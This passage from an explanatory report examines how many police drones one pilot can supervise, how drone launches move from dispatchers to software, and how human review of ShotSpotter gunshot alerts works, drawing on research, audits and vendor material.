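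Banerjee reported that some pilots were handling two separate calls at once, with drones from different docks. In his example, one drone watches a house in case a suspect leaves, while the pilot uses the other to deal with an armed person somewhere else. He advised against trying this with two car chases.

Russie is more cautious. He said a pilot can't watch four screens and give four sets of updates, and that he can't break his focus when he is guarding the back of a house. In a car chase, he may send drones ahead to streets where the driver could turn, but he usually asks colleagues to take over some of them. He can control three himself, but he has to take his eyes off the car to do it.

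Banerjee's example shows why Russie's caution is reasonable. The quiet house seems to need little attention, but the drone is there so the pilot can see anyone who runs out, and the pilot may be looking at the other screen when that happens. The officers around the house may also have moved back because they believe somebody is watching the door.

### A formula for the limit

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate *fan-out*. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from this formula:

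drones per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can go without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. If a drone can fly unattended for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of work, the operator can attend to three others in the meantime, for a total of four drones. If it can fly unattended for only 60 seconds, the limit is three. A drone following someone on foot needs almost constant attention, so its pilot can fly only that one.

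If each drone needs 30 seconds of a pilot's time in every two minutes, one pilot can supervise at most four, with no time to spare. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Three of these drones would keep the pilot busy 75% of the time, so a department that applied the 70% figure would limit each pilot to two.

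The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice a drone may have to wait because the operator is busy with another or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time:

drones per operator = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone can be neglected for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of interaction, one pilot can supervise up to four drones. An average wait of 15 seconds lowers that limit to three, and a wait of 60 seconds lowers it to two.

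To measure the effect of waiting time, the researchers simulated one person supervising four highly automated military aircraft. The aircraft started with assigned routes and targets. The operator monitored them on two screens, changed the plans when something unexpected happened, and gave the orders to arm and fire. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of aircraft one operator could supervise by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not realize that an aircraft needed them. The number still fell by 36% under the most automated arrangement, in which the operator dealt only with exceptions. A predicted limit of four aircraft would therefore fall to between one and two in the worst case, and to between two and three with the most automation.

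Those percentages come from a simulated air attack and don't apply directly to a police department. The formula also gives an upper limit, not a recommended number. Still, the percentages suggest that automation saves less attention than it appears to. A drone that flies itself needs help less often, but a pilot who seldom has to step in may be slower to notice when it needs help.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, a 2004 study that used simulated search robots, divide interaction time into four parts:

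- checking all the robots and choosing which one needs attention
- remembering what that robot was doing and why
- working out what to do next
- giving the command

They expected the checking and remembering to take longer as the number of robots grew. Giving the command was a minor part of the work when someone had several robots, but it is the part that Skydio's one-click launch shortens most. Skydio's automatic routing helps more, because a drone on its way to a call can fly without the pilot's attention for a minute or two. Once the drone arrives, the pilot has to watch the scene, interpret it and talk to the officers, and neither feature speeds that up.

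Olsen and Wood also found that they had overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone. Users often stepped in early because they could see problems coming, or gave the robot a short, safe task because they didn't trust it with a longer one. Russie describes the opposite habit and repeatedly advises other departments to trust the technology. Such trust lets a pilot handle more drones, provided it is justified. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied teams of operators controlling several robots, and their simulation suggested that operators may do better when they work below capacity.

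### When two scenes need the pilot at once

A pilot's average workload doesn't show how often several drones need attention at once. Suppose a pilot has drones over four separate scenes, and each scene needs full attention 40% of the time, independently of the others. At any given moment, there is a 13% chance (0.6 to the fourth power) that no scene needs attention and a 35% chance that exactly one does. The other 52% of the time, two or more scenes need the pilot at once, and at least one has to wait.

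| Share of time each scene needs attention | Two scenes: both at once | Four scenes: two or more at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 18% |
| 40% | 16% | 52% |

The jump from two drones to four is therefore much larger than it looks. A pilot supervising two fairly quiet scenes will rarely have to choose between them, while a pilot supervising four busy ones will have to choose more than half the time.

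Real emergencies are less independent than this. Banerjee said that crime doesn't come in "smooth waves" and that three urgent incidents may arrive together. Several drones may also be at the same incident, where one event, such as a suspect running out of a building, affects them all. In a sudden storm, a network failure or an encounter with a passing helicopter, every drone a pilot has in the air can need attention at once.

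Shared causes make the worst overlaps much more common, even if they don't increase the total time in which scenes overlap. Each of the four quiet scenes needs attention 20% of the time. Over a 16-hour day, about as long as the Las Vegas team operates, all four need the pilot at once for only about 90 seconds if they are independent. If half of each scene's demand instead comes from events that affect all four, the time when two or more need the pilot at once falls slightly, from 18% to 16%, but the time when all four do rises to about an hour and a half a day. Average workload is the same in both cases, so a department that planned its staffing around it would miss this increase.

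Departments can reduce the danger by having a colleague ready to take over a drone, as Las Vegas does. This works best when at least one pilot is free, which is hardest to arrange when many calls come in at once. Extra drones are also attractive at those times, and Stoltz said the staffing savings were greatest in peak hours.

### Watching for something rare

A pilot can also miss things when very little is happening. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after British radar operators had begun to miss signs of submarines during long watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had people watch a pointer that stepped around a blank dial once a second. Twelve times in each half-hour of a two-hour session, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key. People missed about 15% of these jumps in the first half-hour and more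 than a quarter after that. They did not decline in the same way when they alternated half-hours of watching and rest, which makes it harder to defend the fact that the two FAA waivers require no breaks.

People are more likely to miss rare targets, even when they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up each search sooner.

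Neither experiment closely resembles a drone pilot's work. A man running from a house is easier to notice than a slightly longer jump on a dial, and the pilot has a radio and colleagues to help. But a pilot who watches a silent house by drone for an hour is doing roughly what Mackworth's subjects did, and a second active call makes the pilot less likely to be looking when the door opens. The same problems arise when the pilot monitors a returning drone, which nearly always lands by itself.

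Alerts can help, since a system that detects movement at the door can call the pilot back to that screen. But *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) warns that strong alerts can improve performance in the short term while narrowing the operator's attention, so that the operator loses sight of the wider situation. The paper draws on design work with Danish and Spanish emergency services and with security staff at a power plant. The crews wanted drones that could work without constant attention but that people could still understand and override. In the researchers' prototype, software turns a spoken or written instruction into flight plans, which the operator previews and approves before the drones move.

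This position paper is about how to design such systems and does not measure how many drones a firefighter or police officer can supervise. The evidence on that still comes mainly from simulations with other kinds of operators and from pilots like Russie describing their own work.

### What 4,500 avoided conflicts show

Skydio has more data on whether its drones avoid one another. Docks on the same roof can be as little as six feet apart, so drones often meet while taking off and landing. Clark explains in *Cloud-Coordinated, Collision-Free* that each drone reports its position to Skydio's servers, which assign it a priority. If two drones might collide in the next few seconds, the one with lower priority hovers until the other has passed, usually for a little under five seconds. A drone that loses its connection automatically gets priority over the others.

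According to Charlton, the system had handled more than 4,500 of these events by the end of February 2026 with no reported failures. As with the 48,000 BEYOND flights, a clean record only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. By the rule of three (three divided by the number of trials), that limit is one in 1,500 events, with 95% confidence. Clark gives a later total of more than 10,000 events, or about one per 3.5 flight hours, but doesn't give the number of failures. At that pace, a failure rate of one in 1,500 would mean one failure in about 5,000 flight hours.

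Few of those failures would end in a collision, because the software counts an event whenever two drones could hit each other if they flew directly at one another. Most such pairs would have passed safely. On this reading, the record is quite reassuring.

The calculation depends on complete reporting, but the software can count only the conflicts it detects. If it missed one and the drones passed a few feet apart, the event would not be among the 4,500, and a pilot looking at another screen might never know. The calculation also assumes that the events are independent. A server outage or a faulty update could affect every drone on a roof at once, and thousands of successes on normal days reveal little about how the system would perform then.

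The system covers only Skydio's own drones. The drone pilot still has to respond to a helicopter, and can pause every drone, make them all descend to 100 feet or bring them all home with a single click. This gives the pilot quick and real control, but it also disturbs the view of every scene, even those far from the helicopter.

Leaving drone-to-drone conflicts to software is still sensible, because a person watching four video feeds has too little time to work out which of two drones should stop when they are seconds from colliding. But the record covers only how well pilots handle these conflicts. A pilot could have a perfect score and still miss a suspect leaving the house that officers outside were relying on the drone to watch.

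## How the decision to launch passes from a dispatcher to software

On Chula Vista's first drone flights, an officer read the dispatch queue and chose which calls to send a drone to. Software can now pick out the call, fill in the address and plan the route, and several vendors offer software that also launches the drone. Most departments that have described their procedure still have a person order the take-off, but that person often has less to decide than the Chula Vista officer did.

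### Four degrees of control over a launch

Launch arrangements differ in how much they leave to a person:

- In a *chosen* launch, a person looks through the calls and picks one.
- In a *suggested* launch, software picks out the call and a person clicks to send the drone.
- In a *recallable* launch, the drone takes off by itself and a person may call it back.
- In an *unattended* launch, no person is involved.

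A human is in the loop for chosen and suggested launches, and on the loop for recallable launches. Recallable and unattended launches are both auto-launches, because nobody approves the individual flight.

Advertising tends to blur the last two. Flock Safety, which sells license plate readers and gunshot detectors as well as drones, describes launch systems that deploy drones "without human intervention." Elsewhere, it tells departments that the FAA requires some human oversight and that they will need a few pilots. Both statements can be true if the drone takes off by itself and a pilot then supervises it, in which case the launch is recallable.

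| Trigger | Ordinary arrangement | Most automatic arrangement advertised |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in the dispatch system | Chosen | Recallable |
| Live 911 audio | Chosen | Recallable |
| 911 call flagged by AI | Suggested | Suggested |
| Gunshot alert | Suggested | Recallable |
| License plate hit | Suggested | Recallable |
| Building alarm | Suggested | Suggested |
| Officer's distress signal | Suggested | Recallable |

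### From the trigger to the click

The oldest trigger is an entry in the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system. The call-taker enters an address, a call type and a priority, and Skydio's software marks the location on the pilot's screen. The pilot reads the details and decides whether to launch. Without this connection between the two systems, the pilot would have to copy the address from one screen to another by hand.

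The number of markers can hurry the pilot, even though a single marker doesn't. The Los Angeles Police Department averages more than 9,000 markers a day, or one every ten seconds. Nobody could consider each of them, so operators can filter the queue by area and priority. An operator who sets a filter decides against many launches at once, without seeing any of the calls. Until an update in May 2026, the filter menu listed only the areas and priorities of calls then in the queue, according to Skydio's release notes (2026), so an operator who set the filters during a quiet spell could overlook a whole category of calls.

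Motorola Solutions' *The rise of Drone as First Responder (DFR)* describes a setting that launches the drone as soon as a call-taker enters a high-priority call, leaving the pilot no time before take-off. In effect, the call-taker orders the launch by choosing a priority code, probably while thinking about which officers to send.

Call-takers need time to enter a call because they are also questioning someone who may be panicking. Flock911, released in April 2025, lets the pilot skip that wait by transcribing the call in the flight software as the caller speaks. One click sends the drone along an automatic route to the caller's GPS position. Firehouse's *Flock 911 Aerodome Prompts Drone Launches During 9-1-1 Calls* (2025) reports that the company calls this "negative response time," meaning that the drone can arrive before the usual dispatch clock starts. The pilot still chooses the call,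 but may have read only its first few sentences. The caller may also be across the street from the incident or already driving away from it.

Winston-Salem, North Carolina, has a similar link. Skydio reports that patrol officers there used to take more than four minutes to begin responding, and that a drone is now airborne within ten seconds of the 911 call. But Skydio's *FAQs about DFR* says take-off takes 15 to 20 seconds after the click, so the ten-second count probably starts partway through the call. If it starts when someone answers the phone, the drone leaves before the caller has finished explaining what is wrong.

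The Fairfax County Police Department in Virginia announced in July 2026 that AI trained on the county's dispatch protocols was transcribing 911 calls and identifying incidents that qualified for a drone. The software alerts staff at the department's real-time crime center, who can send a drone while the dispatcher is still questioning the caller. The department emphasizes that dispatchers still make the dispatch decisions, but those decisions cover officers and fire engines, and the crime center can apparently launch the drone without asking the dispatcher first.

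Motorola's version flags words such as "gun" or "heart attack" and suggests a launch to the pilot. It can flag a call by mistake, as when a caller says that a man has no gun, but a pilot who reads the transcript can catch the error. A call that the software misses is harder to catch, because no prompt appears and the pilot has no particular reason to look.

In Omaha, two people make decisions before a police drone leaves for a gunshot alert. Microphones pick up a bang, a computer locates it, and a human reviewer confirms that it was gunfire, all within about 60 seconds. The alert then appears on the police pilot's screen, and the pilot can launch in about 20 seconds. The drone climbs to 200 feet, flies itself to the location and is typically there within 90 seconds. This account comes from *ShotSpotter and Drones as First Responder*, by SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter detector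 that Omaha uses. If a confirmed alert launched the drone automatically, the reviewer would still decide whether the sound was gunfire, but no pilot would decide whether to fly.

BRINC, a drone manufacturer, recommends launching before the reviewer has finished. Its *DFR Is Now Core 911 Infrastructure. And the Integrations Have to Match* advises departments to "deploy on the alert, not on the confirmation," because a drone that finds only a backfiring car can fly home. This would save about a minute. BRINC calls the downside of a false launch trivial. The flight does use little electricity, but it matters more to the people the drone flies over, and to the next caller if the drone is not in its dock.

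When an automated license plate reader (ALPR) recognizes a wanted plate, the pilot is under more time pressure, because a car traveling at 40 miles an hour is a mile away after 90 seconds. Flock's system prepares the drone with the camera's location, and the pilot sends it with one click. Flock Safety's *The Best Drones for Law Enforcement* (2026) also advertises automatic launches for plate hits, gunshots and calls for service, "with human oversight." Prosper, Texas, paid for its Flock drones partly with a state grant for reducing car theft, according to the Town of Prosper's *Press Conference & Public Information Session* (2025), so plate hits were probably a large part of the appeal.

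Building alarms work much like gunshot alerts. In Flock Safety's product for private security teams, an operator clicks one button to launch a drone after a camera or audio alert, and the system also connects to common alarm panels. BRINC's system can launch a drone immediately to an officer's last known position when the officer's radio sends an emergency signal, and it can send one to look for smoke after lightning strikes dry, remote country. These are probably the best cases for auto-launch, because an officer who presses an emergency button has already decided that help should come, and a drone over remote country films few people.

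### What vendors advertise and what departments do

Advertising and practice differ most over gunshot alerts. A SoundThinking datasheet (2025) states that when an alert arrives "the drone automatically launches," often reaching the scene in one to three minutes. But according to the company's *How Pueblo PD Uses ShotSpotter and BRINC Drone Integration*, police in Pueblo, Colorado, require approval before a drone launches. The reasons given are weather such as wind, other missions in the area, and whether the alert is within the drones' range.

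Pueblo's stated reasons for keeping a person in the decision concern whether the drone can make the flight, not the alert itself. Docks can carry weather sensors, and flight software can track other drones and calculate whether a location is in range. Once Pueblo trusts software to check these things, those reasons will no longer apply. SoundThinking's account already describes automatic deployment as the plan for when the system is "fully operational." If the department also wants someone to judge whether a flight is worth making, it would need to state that as a separate reason.

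The City of Lancaster, California, gives a firmer public assurance in *Lancaster Police Department Launches Drone as a First Responder Program* (2026), which describes "human-piloted" flights with "controlled launches and manual oversight" but acknowledges that some automation supports rapid deployment. That rules out unattended launches but leaves open whether the pilot picks the call or accepts a suggestion. The Boston Police Department (2026) is similarly brief about its trial of BRINC drones. The drones can launch within seconds of a 911 call or a ShotSpotter alert, and certified department pilots operate them.

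Montevideo may have gone further by letting software launch drones without an operator's approval. Ghosh (2026) announced in *Uruguay's Ministry of Interior speeds critical incident response* that the ministry was connecting the city's gunshot detectors to "automated drone dispatch." Ghosh is the marketing manager of FlytBase, which supplies the software. DroneDJ's *Hear a gunshot?*, based on the announcement, reports that the system can send a nearby drone automatically. Neither account specifies whether an operator approves each flight. The detectors produced 2,492 alerts in 2024, according to SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter Expansion Further Enhances Public Safety in Montevideo, Uruguay*, so sending a drone automatically to every alert could mean about seven launches a day.

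In 2024, Bee Cave, a Texas town of about 10,000 people, hoped to have the country's first "fully autonomous" drone program. Under the plan Magill (2024) described in *Bee Cave, Texas*, someone would first decide that a 911 call merited a drone, and a police pilot would enter the location. The drone would then take off and fly there by itself. The closest the plan came to an unattended launch was the relief flight, in which a drone with a low battery would automatically request a replacement from another base. Bee Cave seems never to have run a program in which drones answered calls without a person's decision.

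Bee Cave started flying drones and later received an FAA waiver. In FOX 7 Austin's *Bee Cave Police Department receives waiver to use autonomous drones*, police chief Brian Jones called the drones "completely autonomous" and said the town no longer needed observers or a pilot physically flying them. He did not say who orders a launch. In Austin Startups' *Bee Cave Pilot Launch*, the drones' manufacturer describes them as "remotely operated by Bee Cave public safety." As far as the public record shows, a person still orders launches.

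EFF interprets the surge in FAA waivers as a shift from human-operated surveillance to "AI-based autonomous drone use." This is largely true of flying, but people still decide whether to launch, at least in the US departments that have described their procedures. Vendors already sell settings that let software make that decision.

Skydio has also changed how it describes those settings. In February 2026, it advertised that its software could "automatically initiate" launches from gunshot, license plate and other alerts. By August, it said the same kinds of alert gave "an authorized pilot" the information needed to evaluate the event and respond. The product may not have changed, since Skydio's FAQ still describes automatic triggers, with a remote pilot who can take control at any time.

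### What a dispatcher weighs

If a caller sounds drunk or complains about the same neighbor every week, a dispatcher can ask what the caller actually saw. CJTTEC points out that a live call conveys the caller's tone and urgency, most of which a transcript leaves out. Gunshot alerts usually come with no caller. In Pueblo, people phoned 911 about only 608 of 3,383 ShotSpotter alerts over two years.

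Doubt about a report can also be a reason to send a drone. According to Bee Cave's vendor, a caller reported a fire the size of a football field near an apartment complex, and the operator dispatched 20 fire trucks. Live video from the drone then showed a controlled fire at a worksite, and she called off all the trucks. The company is promoting its own product, but a drone is a much cheaper way to check a doubtful report than 20 fire trucks.

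A mental health crisis is harder to judge. A mother might call because her son is holding a kitchen knife and believes people are spying on him. A dispatcher might keep the drone well away from the window, but software that sorts calls by type would probably flag the weapon and suggest a launch. Chula Vista's program grew out of calls like this one, and an early view can help officers keep their distance. The drone may calm the situation or inflame it, depending on something the mother mentions in the second minute of the call.

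The dispatcher can also send someone else, such as an ambulance crew or a counselor, or send nobody, while a launch trigger can only send a drone or not. Once police are watching live video of a man shouting in his yard, sending officers may seem the natural next step even if a counselor would be better.

Departments can involve the people who have this knowledge in the launch. St. Joseph, Missouri, trains its dispatchers as drone pilots, and in Brookhaven the operator who listens to the 911 call requests the flight. But a dispatcher who is flying a drone has less attention for the next caller. Fairfax County avoids this problem by having the crime center's staff launch the drones. They can act on what the caller has said, but they have not questioned the caller themselves.

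### What the seconds are worth

Removing the pilot's approval saves less time than the advertising suggests. Omaha's pilots need about 20 seconds to launch a drone, and the Skydio docks take up most of that time. If the pilot is at the desk and free, an automatic launch would save perhaps five seconds. Launching before the gunshot reviewer finishes would save up to a minute, and launching before the call-taker completes the CAD entry can save several minutes, by Skydio's estimate. Much of the gain therefore comes from alerting the pilot sooner, which a department can do while still requiring human approval.

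Auto-launch saves far more time when the pilot is busy with another drone. If nobody responds to the prompt, a launch that the software only suggests doesn't happen, while one that starts automatically and can be recalled goes ahead. A department short of pilots will see this as the main advantage of auto-launch, but it also means that drones will launch on their own mostly when nobody has time to check the call.

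There is still a good argument for launches that a pilot can recall. The drone takes a minute or two to arrive, so the pilot can study the call during the flight and turn the drone around before it reaches the scene. This gives the pilot more time to think than a prompt to approve the launch does, without delaying the drone. It works only if the pilot is free to study the call, and a recall cannot undo a take-off into high wind.

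There is little evidence that earlier arrival changes outcomes. The best timing figures come from Sweden, where drones carried defibrillators to people with suspected cardiac arrest. Motorola summarizes a four-month trial with 53 suspected cases, of which 14 were eligible for a drone. Twelve drones flew and 11 delivered a defibrillator. In 64% of cases the drone arrived before the ambulance, by a median of 1 minute 52 seconds. In a second study, drones arrived first in 37 cases, by a median of 3 minutes 14 seconds.

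These figures measure only the drone's arrival. Survival also depends on a bystander fetching the defibrillator and using it. Motorola also cites a rule of thumb that the chance of survival falls by ten percent with every minute. By that rule, a three-minute lead could save lives, while the five seconds a pilot spends approving the launch would reduce the chance of survival by less than one percent.

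Police calls provide less information on which to base a launch. ShotSpotter alerts led first responders in Pueblo to 37 victims in two years, and in Montevideo 28 people with gunshot wounds went to hospital in 2024. In both cities that is about one victim for every 90 alerts. A faster drone might help some of those people, but on most flights there would be nobody to rescue, and the drone would mainly look for suspects and evidence. On Pueblo's first operational flight after it linked ShotSpotter to its drones, the shooters had already fled, and the drone's thermal camera detected the shell casings.

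The drone in SoundThinking's Omaha example is hypothetical. In 2011, officers there heard gunfire and gave dispatchers the wrong direction, which a ShotSpotter alert corrected within 60 seconds. The armed suspect was then wounded in an officer-involved shooting, and officers found the original victim dead in an alley. The writer, who used to work for the Omaha police, argues that a drone would have shown officers the alley before they entered it. That might have made the encounter safer, but nothing in the account suggests the victim would have lived.

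A police division chief in Lakewood, Colorado, credits drones with 115 arrests in 22 weeks and calls the drone the critical component in every one, according to Skydio's *The command center for Drone as First Responder*. Without comparing these calls to similar ones with no drone or a slower drone, nobody can tell how many of those people officers would have caught anyway. CJTTEC suggests that departments track use of force with and without drone assistance, which would begin to provide such comparisons.

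### When the click becomes a habit

When a pilot opens a call in Skydio's launch software, the location is already filled in. Skydio tells the pilot to "confirm the launch," and the drone is airborne in less than 16 seconds. The software plans a route around buildings, boundaries and restricted airspace. This saves work, but it also lets a pilot send a drone without assessing the call.

The pilot also has more reason to approve a launch than to refuse one. A needless flight usually draws no complaint, while a pilot who declines a call that turns out badly may have to explain why. The results that departments like to publicize, such as arrests and first arrivals, come only from flights.

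How automatic a pilot's approval becomes probably depends on what prompts the flight. With 9,000 markers a day and a limited number of drones, pilots have to pass over nearly every call, so they still have to choose. But the department has already defined gunshot alerts and AI-flagged calls as worth a flight. If 98 of every 100 such prompts deserve a drone, a pilot who approves all of them unread won't prevent the two unwarranted flights, and a supervisor who checks a handful of flights will probably find nothing wrong.

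The most direct evidence would be a log of launches that pilots declined, but none appears to be public for any of these departments. Skydio's public dashboard gives the date, time, path and purpose of each flight. In Fort Worth, Flock Safety's system records where, when and why a drone flew, and Omaha logs flight paths and camera activity. None of these descriptions includes a record of declined launches.

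Such a log should be easy to keep, since the software displays the prompt and receives the click. It would need to record the times of the prompt and the click, the pilot's decision, and a short reason for any refusal. If pilots refused 40 of 1,000 gunshot prompts, all because of wind, the department would know that they were checking the weather and could consider leaving that to a sensor. If they refused some because a counselor was already on the way, the department would know that they were still judging the calls. If they refused none and always clicked within two seconds, auto-launch would have produced the same flights.

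## Why human confirmation of an alert can become a formality

Someone confirms a gunshot alert before it reaches a drone pilot. In cities that use ShotSpotter, that person works for the vendor, SoundThinking, and hears only a few seconds of sound. The pilot who then approves the launch usually knows little beyond what the alert contains.

Court cases and city audits have revealed more about human confirmation of alerts than about most other checks in drone programs. The company's reviewers do overrule the software, but nobody outside the company has measured how often they are right. The pilot's later approval is closer to a formality.

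### From a bang to an alert

For its ShotSpotter system, SoundThinking mounts 15 to 20 microphones per square mile on light poles and similar structures. They pick up impulsive sounds, which start loudly and fade fast. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking’s Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, lists many sources of such sounds besides gunfire, including firecrackers, backfiring cars, nail guns and hammers. Max works for the public defender's office in Cook County, Illinois, and argues that courts should not accept ShotSpotter evidence until independent tests establish its error rates.

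When at least three sensors detect the same bang, software works out where it came from by comparing the arrival times:

difference in distance = difference in arrival time × speed of sound

Sound travels about 340 meters per second. If a bang reaches one microphone half a second before another, its source is about 170 meters closer to the first. The points on a map that meet that condition form a curve. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source should lie where the two cross.

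Buildings make gunfire harder to locate, because the sound may reach a microphone only after bouncing off a wall. A detour that adds a tenth of a second puts the distance off by 34 meters. New York City's contract counts a location as correct if it is within 25 meters, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024). In a Rochester, New York, murder case that Max cites, ShotSpotter placed the gunfire a mile and a half from where it happened, so a drone sent to that location would have filmed the wrong neighborhood.

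The software also classifies the sound as gunfire or something else, using a method that SoundThinking keeps secret. Even its customers have trouble describing the method. *ShotSpotter* (2026), the New York Police Department's policy on the system, notes that the department deleted a statement that ShotSpotter uses no artificial intelligence or machine learning after members of the public pointed out that neither term has a standard definition.

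A reviewer at one of the company's centers then listens to a recording that starts one second before the bang and ends one second after it. The reviewer also sees the shape of the sound wave, how many sensors detected it and which direction it came from, and can keep or change the software's label. If the reviewer decides it was gunfire, the police get an alert with the location and the number of shots. In New York in June 2023, the alert arrived an average of 43 seconds after the bang. Transmission and software took up part of that time, so the reviewer had less than 43 seconds on average.

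Until 2011, local dispatchers and police reviewed the sounds. There is still a human in the loop, but that person now works for SoundThinking, the company that sells the alerts. SoundThinking's reviewers have more practice because they listen to suspected gunfire all day, though a local dispatcher was more likely to know that a road crew was working on the corner.

### How often reviewers overrule the software

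In January 2023, Garance Burke and Michael Tarm of the Associated Press reported on a confidential 19-page manual for the reviewers. It tells them to consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether the audio pattern looks like "a sideways Christmas tree," and whether they are 100% certain. It also lets compelling audio outweigh everything else. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert who read the manual for the AP, said that some recordings are obviously gunfire, while with others "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot."

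One such decision became part of a murder case. In 2020, Chicago police accused Michael Williams of shooting a man inside his car. ShotSpotter's software had classified a sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabeled it as a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The reviewer may well have been right about the sound, since somebody had shot the man. But the prosecution relied heavily on ShotSpotter, and a jury would have had no error rate to help it judge the reviewer's decision.

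SoundThinking told the AP that human review is a positive check on the algorithm. Tom Chittum, a vice president, said the company's data on millions of incidents proved reviewers add accuracy and consistency. In 2021, the company had said reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time, and that it employed them for the other 10%. The company did not answer when the AP asked whether that ratio still held.

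Max gives a very different figure. According to a 2022 letter to Chicago city council members, reviewers rejected 94% of the sounds from the city that they considered over eleven months of 2021 (648,332 of 691,392). Max describes all of these as sounds that the software had classified as gunfire. If the software had instead labeled many of them as fireworks or other noise, the reviewers were agreeing with it when they rejected those sounds, and both figures could be true.

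Max argues that a 94% rejection rate means either that the software is very inaccurate or that the reviewers are wrongly rejecting its accurate results. But engineers who want to miss as little gunfire as possible may also deliberately set the software to pass on anything doubtful and leave the reviewers to reject most of it. A reviewer who rejects that many alerts is certainly not approving everything by habit.

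At this volume, however, even a small error rate matters. The Chicago total averages about 2,070 sounds a day, or one every 42 seconds. If every rejected sound was harmless, and reviewers correctly rejected 98% of all harmless sounds, they would still have sent police to about 13,000 harmless sounds, such as firecrackers. Those false alerts would make up nearly a third of the roughly 43,000 that reviewers approved.

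Nobody has published the error rate of the reviewers who check gunshot alerts. Max reports that the company ran its live-fire test on a quiet autumn night, in parking lots and playing fields, with an unusually dense set of microphones. The test measured how much gunfire the system missed but did not measure false alarms. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, told the AP he did not know whether the software and a reviewer together do better than the software alone. He had worked on a study in which a voice-recognition system identified voices more accurately than every human listener. The company could find out whether the same is true of gunshots by playing its reviewers recordings of known origin and scoring their answers with and without the software's label.

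### What police find when they arrive

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts that officers responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Police recorded an outcome for 41,830 of them and found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556, which is 9% of all alerts, or 11% of those with a recorded outcome.

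The New York City Comptroller's auditors sampled eight months of 2022 and 2023 and compared the police department's alert log with its record of confirmed shootings. An alert counted as confirmed if officers found a gun, casings, video, a victim or a witness, made an arrest, or had a 911 call reporting a shooting. Police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts in each month sampled. In June 2023, they confirmed 122 of 940 alerts, or 13%. They classified 47 as unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers, and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

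Researchers at Duke University evaluated a one-year ShotSpotter pilot in Durham, North Carolina, that began in late 2022. The Minneapolis Office of the City Auditor's *Overview of Municipal Evaluations on Gunshot Detection Systems* (2024) gives their main figures, which work out to a confirmation rate of about 16%. ShotSpotter sent alerts for only 26 of the 52 shootings in which someone was wounded or killed, while people called 911 about 50 of them. Some of the missed shootings may have been indoors, where the system is not designed to work, but the researchers attributed eight misses to human or system error.

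| City | Period | Alerts | Confirmed, per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | January 2020 to May 2021 | 50,176 | 9 |
| New York | June 2023 | 940 | 13 |
| Durham | One year from late 2022 | about 1,040 | 16 |

More recent work has focused on whether the alerts are useful. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) contains evidence for both sides. TribLive reported its findings that fewer than 1% of alerts led to arrests and that gunshot injuries had not changed significantly. SoundThinking's *ShotSpotter in Pittsburgh* cites the same report as showing that dispatch was about 63% faster for alerts than for 911 calls. A one-page University of Michigan brief (2026) against renewing Detroit's contract said the system had not sped up police response or deterred gun violence. The brief cites a new causal study of the city by Kinsman, Chaaban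 and colleagues.

### Why an empty street proves little

An alert can be correct even when police find no evidence of a shooting. The shooter may have driven away, and the bullet may have landed in a field. A revolver leaves no casings behind, and someone who fires a pistol can pick them up. Witnesses may stay indoors or refuse to talk. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that the inspector general audited how police used the tool, relied on incomplete data, and did not test the tool itself. It also argues that the recording is itself evidence of gunfire. That argument assumes the reviewer identified the sound correctly, which is the point in dispute.

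Between 13% and 95% of New York's alerts in June 2023 were real, depending on how many of the unsettled ones were gunfire rather than false alarms. The police department cannot narrow that range much because it does not track whether evidence turns up later.

SoundThinking reports an accuracy of 97%, which is above the top of that range. Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022) checked the calculation behind this figure at the company's request. Police can report alerts they think were wrong and shootings they think the system missed, and the company investigates and decides whether there was an error. It counts every alert as correct unless it has found an error. From 2019 to 2021, customers reported that there had been no gunfire for only 0.36% of alerts. The New York police classified 5% of their June 2023 alerts as unfounded, about 14 times that rate.

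Officers who find an empty street usually have nothing to report, because they don't know what made the noise. Max obtained a list of the 27 correction notices that Chicago sent the company in 2020. Police responded to 34,167 alerts that year, according to the inspector general's monthly counts, so Chicago sent about one correction for every 1,265 alerts.

Edgeworth tested whether customers' underreporting of errors could have skewed its results. Its analysts recalculated the results first without the customers that reported least, then as if those customers had reported somewhat more. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point each time. This shows that underreporting by a few police departments did not distort the average, but the test cannot detect a problem that affects nearly all of them, such as having no way to recognize a false alarm.

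New York's contract has a similar blind spot. It measures performance by this formula:

performance = alerts sent / (alerts sent + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in February 2022, the company sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed five, for a score of 78% against a target of 90%. The formula counts every alert as a success, so another 165 false alarms would have raised the score to 90%.

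### What a hundred alerts teach pilots and officers

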